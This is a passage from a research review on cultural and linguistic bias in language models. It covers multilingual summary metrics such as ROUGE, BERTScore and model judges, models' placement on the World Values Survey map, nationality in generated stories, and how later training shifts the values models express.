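Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss from 11.56% to 8.21%, and the rewritten texts stayed slightly closer to the originals in meaning. Across the five models, however, the more expressions a model lost, the higher it scored for meaning, from 0.589 out of 1 for Qwen3-8B to 0.857 for Mistral-7B. This suggests a trade-off between keeping the expressions and keeping the meaning, although Navneet and colleagues conclude that there is none.

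Some of the changes may also not have been losses. Someone who asks for correct grammar may want "discuss about" changed to "discuss", and the researchers did not ask speakers of the three varieties what they thought of the changes. The problem is clearer in fiction, because a character's way of speaking is part of the book. A summary that turned a respectful form of address into "hello" could lose what it shows about the relationship between two characters, while ROUGE would count only one missing word.

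### Fiction and newer models

Most of these results come from news or short documents, and newer models have replaced BART, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Tests on newer models are less direct. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated Steen and Markert's gender test on eight models. On a scale where higher is fairer, Llama 3B scored 0.75 for summarisation, Claude 4 scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.30, so the stronger models weren't fairer. But the scores compare models after rescaling and don't show how often a summary was biased, so a low score could still reflect few errors.

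In a question-answering test, *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationality labels such as "Italian" with names typical of those nationalities. The models made fewer stereotyped errors with the names, but still made some.

Changing characters' names in fiction can also remove a clue to a story that the model remembers. Jiang and Ferraro found that summaries of TV episodes got much worse when they replaced characters' names with Chinese ones. As a control, they also used different English names, so Phoebe from *Friends* becomes Xiaomei in one version and Susan in another. Both changes remove the familiar name, so a larger drop with Xiaomei would suggest that the model has trouble with Chinese names. However, they replaced only the main characters' names, so everyone else in the Chinese version still has an English name.

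Newer models remain sensitive to names in stories. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models notice hostility behind polite words, using 508 multiple-choice questions about 170 scenes. Renaming the characters lowered the accuracy of four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, by an average of 3.54 to 9.74 points. A fifth model, CPR, did about as well as before. The dialogue and relationships stayed the same, so the new names caused the drop, but the test doesn't show whether memory or culture was responsible.

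Films are closer to books in length. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on writing synopses of 1,012 films from their subtitles. The models captured the basic premise more reliably than the full series of events. A model might therefore leave out an event whatever the character's name, so researchers running a name-swap test on texts this long would need several summaries of each version.

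A swap would also change less of the culture in a novel than in a short biography. If Adaeze, the heroine of the invented Nigerian novel, became Emily, the village, the food and the forms of address would still be Nigerian. This mismatch might cause a model to make mistakes even if it could summarise the original well.

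## Comparisons of book summaries across languages

If a model's summary of a Polish novel scores lower than its summary of an English one, the Polish summary may be worse, or the scoring method may work less well in Polish. This ambiguity is a serious problem because most comparisons between languages use ROUGE, which treats each form of a word as a different word.

### Word endings and ROUGE

As a formula, the usual F1 form of ROUGE is:

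ROUGE = 2 × matches ÷ (items in the system's summary + items in the reference summary)

The items are single words in both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. In ROUGE-L, though, the number of matches is the length of the longest series of words that both summaries contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

If the reference summary is "Anna helps Marek" and the system writes "Anna supports Marek", two of the three words match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.67. In Polish, the same sentences are *Anna pomaga Markowi* and *Anna wspiera Marka*. The two verbs require different endings on Marek's name, so only "Anna" matches and both scores fall to 0.33, even though the Polish summary is just as good as the English one.

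*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) tested how well automatic scores agree with readers' ratings in eight languages. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarised news articles, and 36 people, mostly native speakers, rated the summaries for coherence and completeness. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the completeness ratings.

| Score | Chinese, Yoruba | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
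|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L on pieces of words | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore, multilingual | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| COMET | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are weak, although the team had damaged a third of the summaries to make the differences in quality larger. For Arabic and Hebrew, summaries with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to get lower ratings. Splitting words into pieces with a tokeniser removed the negative correlation. Reducing words to their dictionary forms helped more, raising the correlation for BLEU, another word-matching score, from −0.10 to 0.40.

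Word endings can explain a weak correlation more easily than a negative one. The correlation may be negative partly because the team pooled Hebrew and Arabic. Hebrew summaries got much higher ratings than Arabic ones (3.5 against 2.7 for completeness), so if they also had lower ROUGE scores, pooling alone could make the correlation negative. The Hebrew raters may also have used a different scale, since the reported spread of their ratings is impossible on the study's scale of 1 to 4. However, Mondshine and colleagues cite an earlier study that found negative correlations in Hebrew alone.

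### Embedding scores and model judges

BERTScore matches each token in one summary with the token in the other that has the most similar embedding, then averages the similarities. It could therefore count *Markowi* and *Marka* as a close match.

BERTScore results can be hard to interpret. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, asked several models to summarise Khmer news in Khmer. Mixtral's summaries were 76% English on average, so most would be useless to someone who reads only Khmer. They still got a BERTScore of 80.3, compared with 86.1 for Aya-101, which wrote almost no English. The difference was much clearer in ROUGE-L, where Mixtral scored 4.8 and Aya-101 scored 13.8.

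COMET is a model that other researchers trained on human ratings of translations. It had the highest correlation of the five scores in every column of the table above, even though it was made for a different task.

Researchers also ask a language model to grade summaries, which doesn't require a reference. This can work well in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in an early test of chatbot answers. But it also warns that model judges often overestimate performance in languages with little training text. The model's grades could therefore hide a real gap between languages, while ROUGE could show a gap that doesn't exist.

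*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether a language model judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. One of its five tasks used 142 summaries of how-to guides, each in 18 languages. All were reference summaries, so the judge should have accepted every one. GPT-4o accepted 66% and gave an average grade of 3.07 out of 5.

They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When GPT-4o could only accept or reject the summaries, its kappa was 0.54. Given how many it accepted, this means its verdicts in any two languages matched about 79% of the time. When it graded the summaries from 1 to 5, its kappa was only 0.28.

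Across all five tasks and models, kappa averaged about 0.3, but this understates how consistent some judges were. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.14 on one set of questions where it accepted 98% of the answers. Its verdicts in two languages would have matched about 96% of the time, but kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every verdict is the same. The low figure for grades is more worrying, since researchers need grades to compare good summaries with slightly better ones.

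Palen-Michel and Lignos found similar signs of problems with M-Prometheus, a judge trained mostly on six languages. Its grades rose with ROUGE and BERTScore in English but were mostly unrelated to them in less-resourced languages. They couldn't afford human ratings, so it is unclear which of the scores was wrong.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of training examples. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that its team found no public datasets of graded answers in Basque or Spanish and machine-translated 100,000 English examples instead. A judge model trained on these translations could process Basque well but still grade answers by standards learned from English.

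The survey found 650 papers on model judges in one large archive of language research, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or less-resourced settings. Eight of these covered summarisation. Most judges in these studies are older models, so current ones may be more consistent.

### Scores on BookSum and Echoes

BookSum has no other languages to compare, but its results help show how much a ROUGE score can reveal about a book summary.

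| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues' best system | 737 million | 39.9 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| OpenAI's system based on GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 |
| Scirè and colleagues' system | 243 million | 42.1 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| Copying the best-matching sentences | None | 46.3 | 9.3 | 17.8 |

For the last row, Kryściński and colleagues used the reference summary to choose sentences from the book that would score well, which a usable system couldn't do. The selected sentences would probably be hard to follow, but they scored higher than all three systems on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

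Summary length also affects ROUGE scores. A fine-tuned BART model got a ROUGE-1 score of 22.8 on single paragraphs and 38.7 on whole books, although whole books are much harder to summarise. The ROUGE-1 score rose because longer summaries share more common words with their references, while the model's BERTScore fell from 0.211 to 0.051. If French reference summaries are longer than English ones, comparing their ROUGE scores could be misleading even if word endings had no effect.

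In 2023, Scirè and colleagues ran a small multilingual test with Echoes. They used the LongT5 model to summarise books in English, machine-translated the summaries into four other languages, and compared the translations with reference summaries in those languages.

| Language of the summary | Examples | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 24 | 17.7 | 0.641 |
| French | 33 | 17.7 | 0.622 |
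| Spanish | 45 | 19.6 | 0.634 |
| Italian | 37 | 22.3 | 0.633 |
| English, with other test books | Not given | 26.0 | 0.560 |

The translated summaries scored 3.7 to 8.3 ROUGE-L points lower than the English ones. But LongT5 processed only English text, so the test doesn't show how well it handles a German or Italian book. The translation program may have introduced errors, and Scirè and colleagues point out that it can get characters' names wrong. The reference summaries also differ in what they cover.

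BERTScore gives the opposite result: all four translations score higher than English, and German scores highest. This is probably because BERTScore usually uses a different model for English, in which case the English scores aren't comparable with the others. The samples are also so small that one German summary scoring 48 points higher would raise the German average by 2 points.

The human ratings are inconclusive because they came from one English speaker and covered only short tales in English, but they give another reason to distrust ROUGE. One version of BART had the highest ROUGE-L score in the main experiment, at 26.7, but was rated only 1.61 out of 5 for factual consistency. Another version, which summarised a book in chunks, was rated higher for consistency, at 2.19, despite a ROUGE-L score of only 13.8.

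Scirè and colleagues also found that LongT5 did worst on epic poems and reasonably well on fairy tales. A language with more epic poems in its test set could look harder to summarise for that reason alone.

### Long texts in 26 languages

Some tests avoid ROUGE by asking questions with only one correct answer. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) hid sentences containing "magic numbers" in long passages from books and asked models to find them. Their benchmark, ONERULER, covers 26 languages, and native speakers translated the instructions.

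With passages of about 8,000 tokens, models scored 11 percentage points higher in the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles than in the five with the fewest. At 128,000 tokens, the gap was 34 points. A model that seems to work well on short stories in Swahili or Tamil may therefore do much worse on a novel.

English, however, came sixth on the longer passages. Models averaged 83.9% in English, 88% in Polish and 62.1% in Chinese, which was fourth from last despite its large amount of training text. The English average was lower partly because o3-mini scored only 67% in English at the longest length, compared with 92% in Polish. The model often answered that there was no number when there was one.

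The tests used different books in different languages. The English passages came from *Little Women*, the Polish ones from a novel by Maria Dąbrowska and the Chinese ones from Lu Xun's *Call to Arms*. In one Chinese test, o3-mini had to find a hidden sentence giving the number for the word "book". It instead used a passage in which Lu Xun's narrator opens a history book and sees the two characters for "eat people", and it answered "2". The test would not have produced this error with a different Chinese book.

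The Korean book has only about 12,000 tokens, so the longer Korean tests must have repeated it or used other text. In the main results, every model received the same number of tokens, which can cover different amounts of text. One Tamil document takes 42,124 tokens with Gemini's tokeniser and 103,990 with Qwen's, so Qwen would receive much less of the story. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on identical texts, and their main conclusions didn't change much.

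Some of the gap comes from the language of the instructions rather than the language of the book. With a Korean text of 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 61% to 78% when the instructions were in English instead of Korean. Asking in English might therefore produce a better summary of a Korean novel, at least from models of that generation.

Finding a number is much easier than summarising a plot, so these gaps aren't estimates of how much worse the summaries would be. The models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, are also old, and newer ones can read far more text. Hicke and colleagues gave models such as GPT 5.4 novels of up to 488,101 tokens, almost four times the length of the longest passage in ONERULER, but the text was in English.

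Tests that use Chinese novels, such as CNNSum and LongNovel, are closer to the real task of summarising books, but their novels and reference summaries differ too much from those in English tests for a comparison to isolate the effect of language.

### News summaries as a substitute

News is easier to collect in many languages than novels with summaries. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) built *MLSUM* from articles in one newspaper for each of five languages, plus an existing English dataset. They trained a model based on multilingual BERT separately for each language. The table compares its ROUGE-L scores with those of two simpler methods, one of which copies the sentences that best match the reference summary.

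| Language | First three sentences | Trained model | Best-matching sentences | Trained model as a share of best-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 33.1 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 80% |
| Turkish | 28.9 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 72% |
| French | 19.7 | 25.1 | 37.7 | 67% |
| English | 35.2 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 66% |
| Spanish | 13.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 57% |
| Russian | 5.9 | 9.5 | 29.8 | 32% |

The trained model scored 10 points higher in English than in French, but copying the first three sentences of each article, which requires no understanding, produced an even larger gap. The model's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it understood English better. The newspapers differ in where they put the main facts and how long their summaries are. When the model's score in each language is divided by the score for the best-matching sentences, English and French are almost equal. Russian is still far behind, but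 it had only about a tenth as many training articles.

One method, TextRank, did seem to favour English. It picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the article, so it should work in any language. In English it scored 28.6, or 86% of the 33.3 scored by an early neural network, but in the other languages it scored only 37% to 65% as much as that network. Scialom and colleagues suspect that TextRank's settings suit English too closely. This is evidence of bias in the tool, although the English articles also came from different newspapers.

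*LR-Sum* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, 2022) extended this kind of test to 40 languages, using articles from Voice of America, a US government-funded broadcaster. In some less-resourced languages, copying sentences still worked at least as well as a trained model.

Their 2025 study tested newer models. The smaller models often answered in English, especially when the target language didn't use the Latin alphabet. Llama 3 8B's Georgian summaries were 45% English on average, and its Macedonian summaries were 0.3% English. The larger models, Gemma 3, Aya-Expanse and Llama 3.3, mostly wrote in the right language but sometimes added comments in English.

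Even the larger models scored below mT5, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on news in many languages. In Khmer, mT5 got 31.3 on ROUGE-L and the best of the larger models got 15.0. In Macedonian the scores were closer, at 20.9 and 16.4. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of the reference summaries, which raises its ROUGE scores, so readers might see a smaller difference.

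Palen-Michel and Lignos also tried translating each article into English, summarising the translation and translating the summary back. For Gemma 3, this lowered ROUGE-L in 12 of 13 languages, from an average of 16.1 to 13.1. Translating twice seems to lose more than the model gains by summarising in English, even though English may be its strongest language. A translator would have many more chances to make mistakes in a novel, though the summary might not need every detail.

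Native speakers' ratings would be a better guide than any of these scores. In the eight-language study, Yoruba summaries averaged 3.1 for completeness, the same as Spanish summaries and just below Chinese (3.2). This is encouraging, but different people rated each language and may have had different standards. The study also had no English summaries, so it can't show how far the other languages were behind English.

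### Separating language from culture

A Nigerian novel written in English tests whether a model can follow a story from a culture that may be less familiar, in a language it handles well. A Norwegian translation of an American novel has a more familiar setting but tests the model in a weaker language. The warning about English literature applies to both, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

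None of these studies varies the language and the book independently. ONERULER uses a different book for each language. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* includes both English and foreign classics, but only in English, and the models have probably memorised them.

A first test could use existing data from Hicke and colleagues, who have 36 machine summaries of each of 150 novels, including 21 translations. Comparing the 756 summaries of translated novels with those of the other novels would keep the language constant. However, most of the 21 are from French, so the test would provide little evidence about literature from outside Europe.

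*LR-Sum* could support a similar test with news. Part of its English section focuses on Zimbabwe, and it also has articles in Shona and Northern Ndebele, both spoken there. Researchers could compare English summaries about Zimbabwe with English summaries about other places, and then with summaries in the two local languages. But all the articles come from an American broadcaster, so they may have a similar perspective.

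A full test would use American and Norwegian novels, each in both languages. Readers would check what share of the statements in each summary is correct. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Text in English | Text in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| American novels | 92% | 88% |
| Norwegian novels | 89% | 87% |

English texts average 90.5% and Norwegian texts 87.5%, so language accounts for 3 points. American novels average 90% and Norwegian novels 88%, so the book's origin accounts for 2 points. Comparing only the original versions would show a 5-point gap without separating the effects of language and origin. The originals also average 1 point more than the translations, which could be due to translation errors or to models doing better when a book's language and setting match.

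The effect of language would be easier to measure than the effect of culture, because each novel appears in both languages. To measure the effect of culture, researchers have to compare different novels, some of which are much harder to summarise than others. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points between books, they would need about 110 novels from each country for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3 points. With 24 from each (the number of German examples in the Echoes test), the gap would have to be about 6.5 points for the same chance of detection.

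The novels should be similar in length, genre, age and fame. Norwegian and American novels may also have too much in common to reveal a cultural problem, so the test should include novels from less similar cultures. Nigerian novels written in English would be especially useful because researchers could compare them with American ones without translation.

Bilingual readers should rate both language versions, because with separate groups, stricter Norwegian raters could make the model seem weaker in Norwegian. Checking a summary's statements would miss anything it left out, so readers from each book's country should list the events they consider essential before seeing any summaries. The researchers could then count how many of these events each summary includes.

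## Comparisons of models' values and stories with those of human cultures

A summary can get every event right and still present a book through the values of another culture. Researchers have mostly studied models' values with survey questions instead of books, because people in many countries have already answered the same questions. But surveys record the values of living people, so a model that answers like a modern Briton may not have learned those answers from English literature. Generated stories are closer to books, and several studies have tested how much they change when the request names a different nationality.

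### Placing a model on a map of values

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

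Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o:

1. They told the model to answer as an average human being and asked it the ten questions, such as how important God is and whether abortion is ever justifiable.
2. For all but GPT-3, they repeated this with ten versions of the instruction, replacing "average human being" with phrases like "typical person" or "world citizen".
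3. They converted the answers into two coordinates, using the same calculation as for the countries, and averaged them.
4. They measured the straight-line distance between the model and each of 107 countries and territories.

The distance is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

so a model at (3, 1) would be √(9 + 16) = 5 away from a country at (0, −3).

All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then asked each model to answer as a person born and living in a particular country. The table shows how this changed GPT-4o's distance from some countries.

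| Country or territory | No country named | Answering as a person from there |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming a country in the prompt brought the values GPT-4o expressed closer to those of that country's people for 71% of the countries. It almost eliminated the gap for Jordan, but it made GPT-4o resemble Finns much less. The model may have exaggerated what Finland is known for.

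### Newer models and unstable answers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on twelve models, including some from China and one trained for Arabic. The general result held up, since all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half. The exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the instruction's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 points, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study.

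For each model and question, they also calculated

noise ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that the model's answers in those cases varied too much to distinguish it reliably from the others. This doesn't undermine the finding that models share a Western lean, because the ratio compares models with each other, not with countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread between models would be tiny and the ratio could be very high.

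Forcing a model to choose an answer causes other problems. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, so it could not be placed on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered, but 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer on homosexuality. The questions also suit people better than models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some of the survey's questions are more about experience than values, and two of the ten are about happiness and signing petitions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces direct questions with scenarios built around the survey's topics, which may be closer to how people use models. Tao and colleagues also warn that survey answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversations.

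The newest models do better when the question names a country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four of them what share of the population in each of 40 countries would choose each answer (*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*). Their map has a smaller scale, so its distances aren't comparable with those above.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
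|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The average country is only 0.40 from the centre of this map, so the centre would have been a better guide to a typical country than the models' default answers were. Naming the country reduced the models' distance from it by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. Part of the improvement may come from asking about a whole population instead of one person. The survey's results are also public, so the models may have memorised some of them.

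Some errors remained. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories that the models placed least accurately, and three of the four models overstated countries' focus on self-expression. The models' picture of a country was also 4.5 to 7 years out of date on average. When a country's values had changed direction, the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases.

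All of these tests compare a model with a country's average, which may describe few of its people. If half of a country rates abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answered 5 or 6 would almost exactly match that average, even though nobody in the country gave either answer. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) analyses this kind of trade-off between matching a culture and preserving its diversity.

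### Stories for different nationalities

In an early study of stories, *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, a model from 2019, continue the phrase "The French people are", and the same phrase for 192 other nationalities, 100 times each. Software then scored each text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Texts about countries with the most internet users averaged 0.495, and those about countries with the fewest averaged 0.176. Texts about Libyans averaged −0.701, while English-language news articles from or about Libya averaged 0.076. The difference between news and stories probably does not fully explain such a large gap.

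Newer models rarely write anything so hostile, but their stories can be very alike. Rettberg and Wigers used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025). They found the same plot almost everywhere. The main character lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organising a festival or something similar. Romance and serious conflict are rare.

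The national details are mostly superficial. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are titled "The Whispering Pines", and in most of these a young woman meets a forest spirit who warns her that nature is out of balance. Rettberg, who works in Bergen and read the Norwegian stories closely, points out that Freya, a popular name for the heroines, is very rare in Norway today and that deep pine forests aren't usually found beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins the princess and half the kingdom, and he doesn't return to organise a festival.

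Rettberg and Wigers suggest that the shared plot may come from American popular culture. The plot resembles those of Hallmark's television films, 40% of which are about someone returning to their home town, according to a New York Times analysis. However, they ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They requested a "potential" Norwegian story, because without that word the model often summarised existing novels. Asking for a "Norwegian story" may also lead a model to write about national heritage, which a Norwegian novelist might never mention.

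English text can't be the only reason for repetitive plots. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models also produced very similar plots when continuing the opening of a novel, but with a different pattern, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. Models may tend towards one common plot in any language, and the training text, genre or prompt may determine which one.

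In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a story changes with nationality. They had five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, then trained a program to guess the nationality from the text. The program scored 0.968 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini's stories. The team then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality, such as names, foods and sports. After they had removed 11% of the vocabulary, the program did no better than chance. For the other models, they had to remove between 9% and 17%.

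The team concludes that the models insert national details into a common template. For example, some stories for each of the 193 nationalities contained the words "there lived a young boy named", followed by a different name. But the program had learned from complete stories, so it probably relied on the words that the team removed. Despite its failure, the stories may still differ in other ways.

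They also compared every four-word sequence. Before the removal, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared about 1.6% of their sequences, and afterwards they shared 2.1%. Stories for the same nationality still shared slightly more (2.5%). These figures support the idea of stock phrases, but they are too low to show that the stories have the same plot. Two stories can also have the same plot without sharing any phrases. Close reading, as in the Norwegian case, is better evidence about plots, though it covers far fewer stories.

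### Indian readers' judgements

The best evidence from readers comes from India. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories, in English and 13 Indian languages, set in the home regions of 108 readers from 71 places. The readers marked anything wrong in the stories and found at least one problem in 88% of them, with an average of 5.4 per story.

Their categories came from earlier discussions of stories by GPT-4. One participant said, "I would say the writer is not from India." In one story, stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, although serving meat there would violate religious custom. In another, a woman visits her local temple and meets the priest, Father Thomas. Some details were correct but overused, such as filter coffee in every South Indian home.

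The 88% includes spelling, grammar and logic as well as culture. Stories in the languages with the least training text had about four times as many problems as English ones, but much of the increase came from language errors. These stories had fewer cultural inaccuracies (0.4 per story, compared with 0.8 in English), partly because they mentioned fewer foods, rituals and other cultural details. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story, at 3.5, but also the fewest cultural details. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 problems and nearly twice as many cultural details, and readers rated its stories the most relatable, at 4.1 out of 5. Counting errors alone would therefore favour a model whose stories include few details of the local culture.

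The study included no stories by Indian writers for comparison, and no American readers' judgements of American stories. Careful readers might find mistakes in those stories too, so the results show that the models' stories had many problems, but not how much worse the models are at writing about India than about the United States.

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the mistakes into questions to check whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. On the English questions based on their own mistakes, the six models answered between 71% and 87% correctly. Guessing may have helped, since 43% of all the English questions were multiple choice or true or false. A question about which dish people don't serve at weddings also points to a problem that the model would have to detect without help when writing a story. Still, the models seem to have much more knowledge of Indian life than they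 use in their stories.

### Western defaults and knowledge of other cultures

Writers have complained that models' Western default harms them. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool made with a community of writers, reports that models reinforced certain cultural values and erased the writers' own identity. Rettberg and Wigers cite an experiment in which Indian participants' writing moved towards Western norms when they used AI suggestions. Their journal's editing software similarly changed the spelling in their own article to American English, the usual default in generated text, and altered direct quotations. Literature could suffer too, because people are already posting generated stories online and the next models may learn from them.

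A reasonable objection is that a model's default answers don't show what it is capable of. GPT-4o came close to Jordanian values when the prompt mentioned Jordan, and the 2026 models placed most countries fairly accurately. Naming the culture in the prompt seems to work better than changing the prompt's language. Tao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that asking in the local language didn't produce answers matching local surveys, and Daryani and colleagues cite more recent studies in which it didn't consistently help.

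Both positions can be right, because a model can contain detailed information about a culture and still not use it unless asked. Someone in Amman who wants advice on a family quarrel may not think to mention living in Jordan. The evidence that adding context solves the problem is also weaker for fiction than for surveys. Adding a nationality to a story request changed the names and trees more than the plot, although those tests used short prompts and mostly older models. A detailed request to a current model might produce a much less generic story.

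Not everyone wants a model to reflect the typical values of their country. Bhagat and colleagues warn against treating "non-Western" people as one group, and they found more problems in stories about small Indian towns than in those about big cities. A model that applied average Indian values to every Indian user would still be stereotyping them.

### Pretraining, later training and company policy

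A Western lean in a model's answers could come from web pages, books, fine-tuning examples, human ratings or the company's rules. Books are probably not the main source of the lean found in the surveys. GPT-4o's default answers were closest to those of present-day Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, but most of the books in BookSum, Echoes and the Harvard collection come from periods when English-speaking societies gave much more weight to religion and obedience and mostly condemned homosexuality. A model that took its values mainly from these books would probably be more traditional than GPT-4o. Modern books could have a different effect.

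Books were also a minority of the training text. According to figures that Rettberg and Wigers reproduce, two book collections together made up 16% of GPT-3's training mix by weight, and web pages made up 82%. GPT-3 is the last model in this series whose mix OpenAI described in any detail.

Later training can change the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. They tested the models throughout training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

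The same small Llama model expressed different views on immigration depending on which dataset it was trained on. WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides.

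Next, they trained models on pairs of answers, one of which human or automatic judges had preferred. They conclude that this rarely changes a model's values, because both answers in a pair usually express similar ones. But one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the training examples more closely. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. The models also exaggerated the mix, so that a model trained on mostly Democratic answers agreed with Democrats even more often than the examples did.

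Another round of ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples restored equal agreement, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left most of the original lean in place. When the researchers used these models to train smaller ones, the smaller models picked up the lean even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A new model could therefore acquire a cultural lean from an older one without being trained on any of the same books.

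These experiments show that later training can override a model's earlier values, but not that it usually does so in commercial products. The groups were American parties, education levels and religions, not countries. Real fine-tuning can also affect models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training and found that Llama and Qwen became more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow them.

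Company policy may affect stories in particular. In GPT-4o mini's Israeli stories, the opponents are usually vague, such as a property developer or some masked individuals, and the Palestinian stories contain little direct violence. Rettberg and Wigers think OpenAI's filtering of the training text and its later safety training probably contributed, along with the model's tendency to produce the average of its training text. Harassment and extremism are sensible subjects for a chatbot to avoid, but many novels are about them. A summariser trained to avoid the same subjects might tone down a violent book from any country.

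Pretraining could still explain part of the models' lean towards self-expression. In the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, adding a second language to the training text changed what English concepts were associated with. But training on another language doesn't necessarily bring a model's survey answers closer to those of people who speak it. Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, still leaned towards self-expression. They asked every question in English, so answers in Chinese might have been different.

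Bhatia and colleagues leave the question of how much pretraining contributes for future work. The models trained only on old books don't answer it either, because their makers didn't compare the models' values with survey results. Researchers could test this by pretraining two models on different books, then fine-tuning one copy of each on WildChat and another on Alpaca. All four fine-tuned models would then answer the survey and write stories. The survey answers might well depend mostly on the fine-tuning and the plots more on the books, since instruction examples contain many opinions but very few novels.
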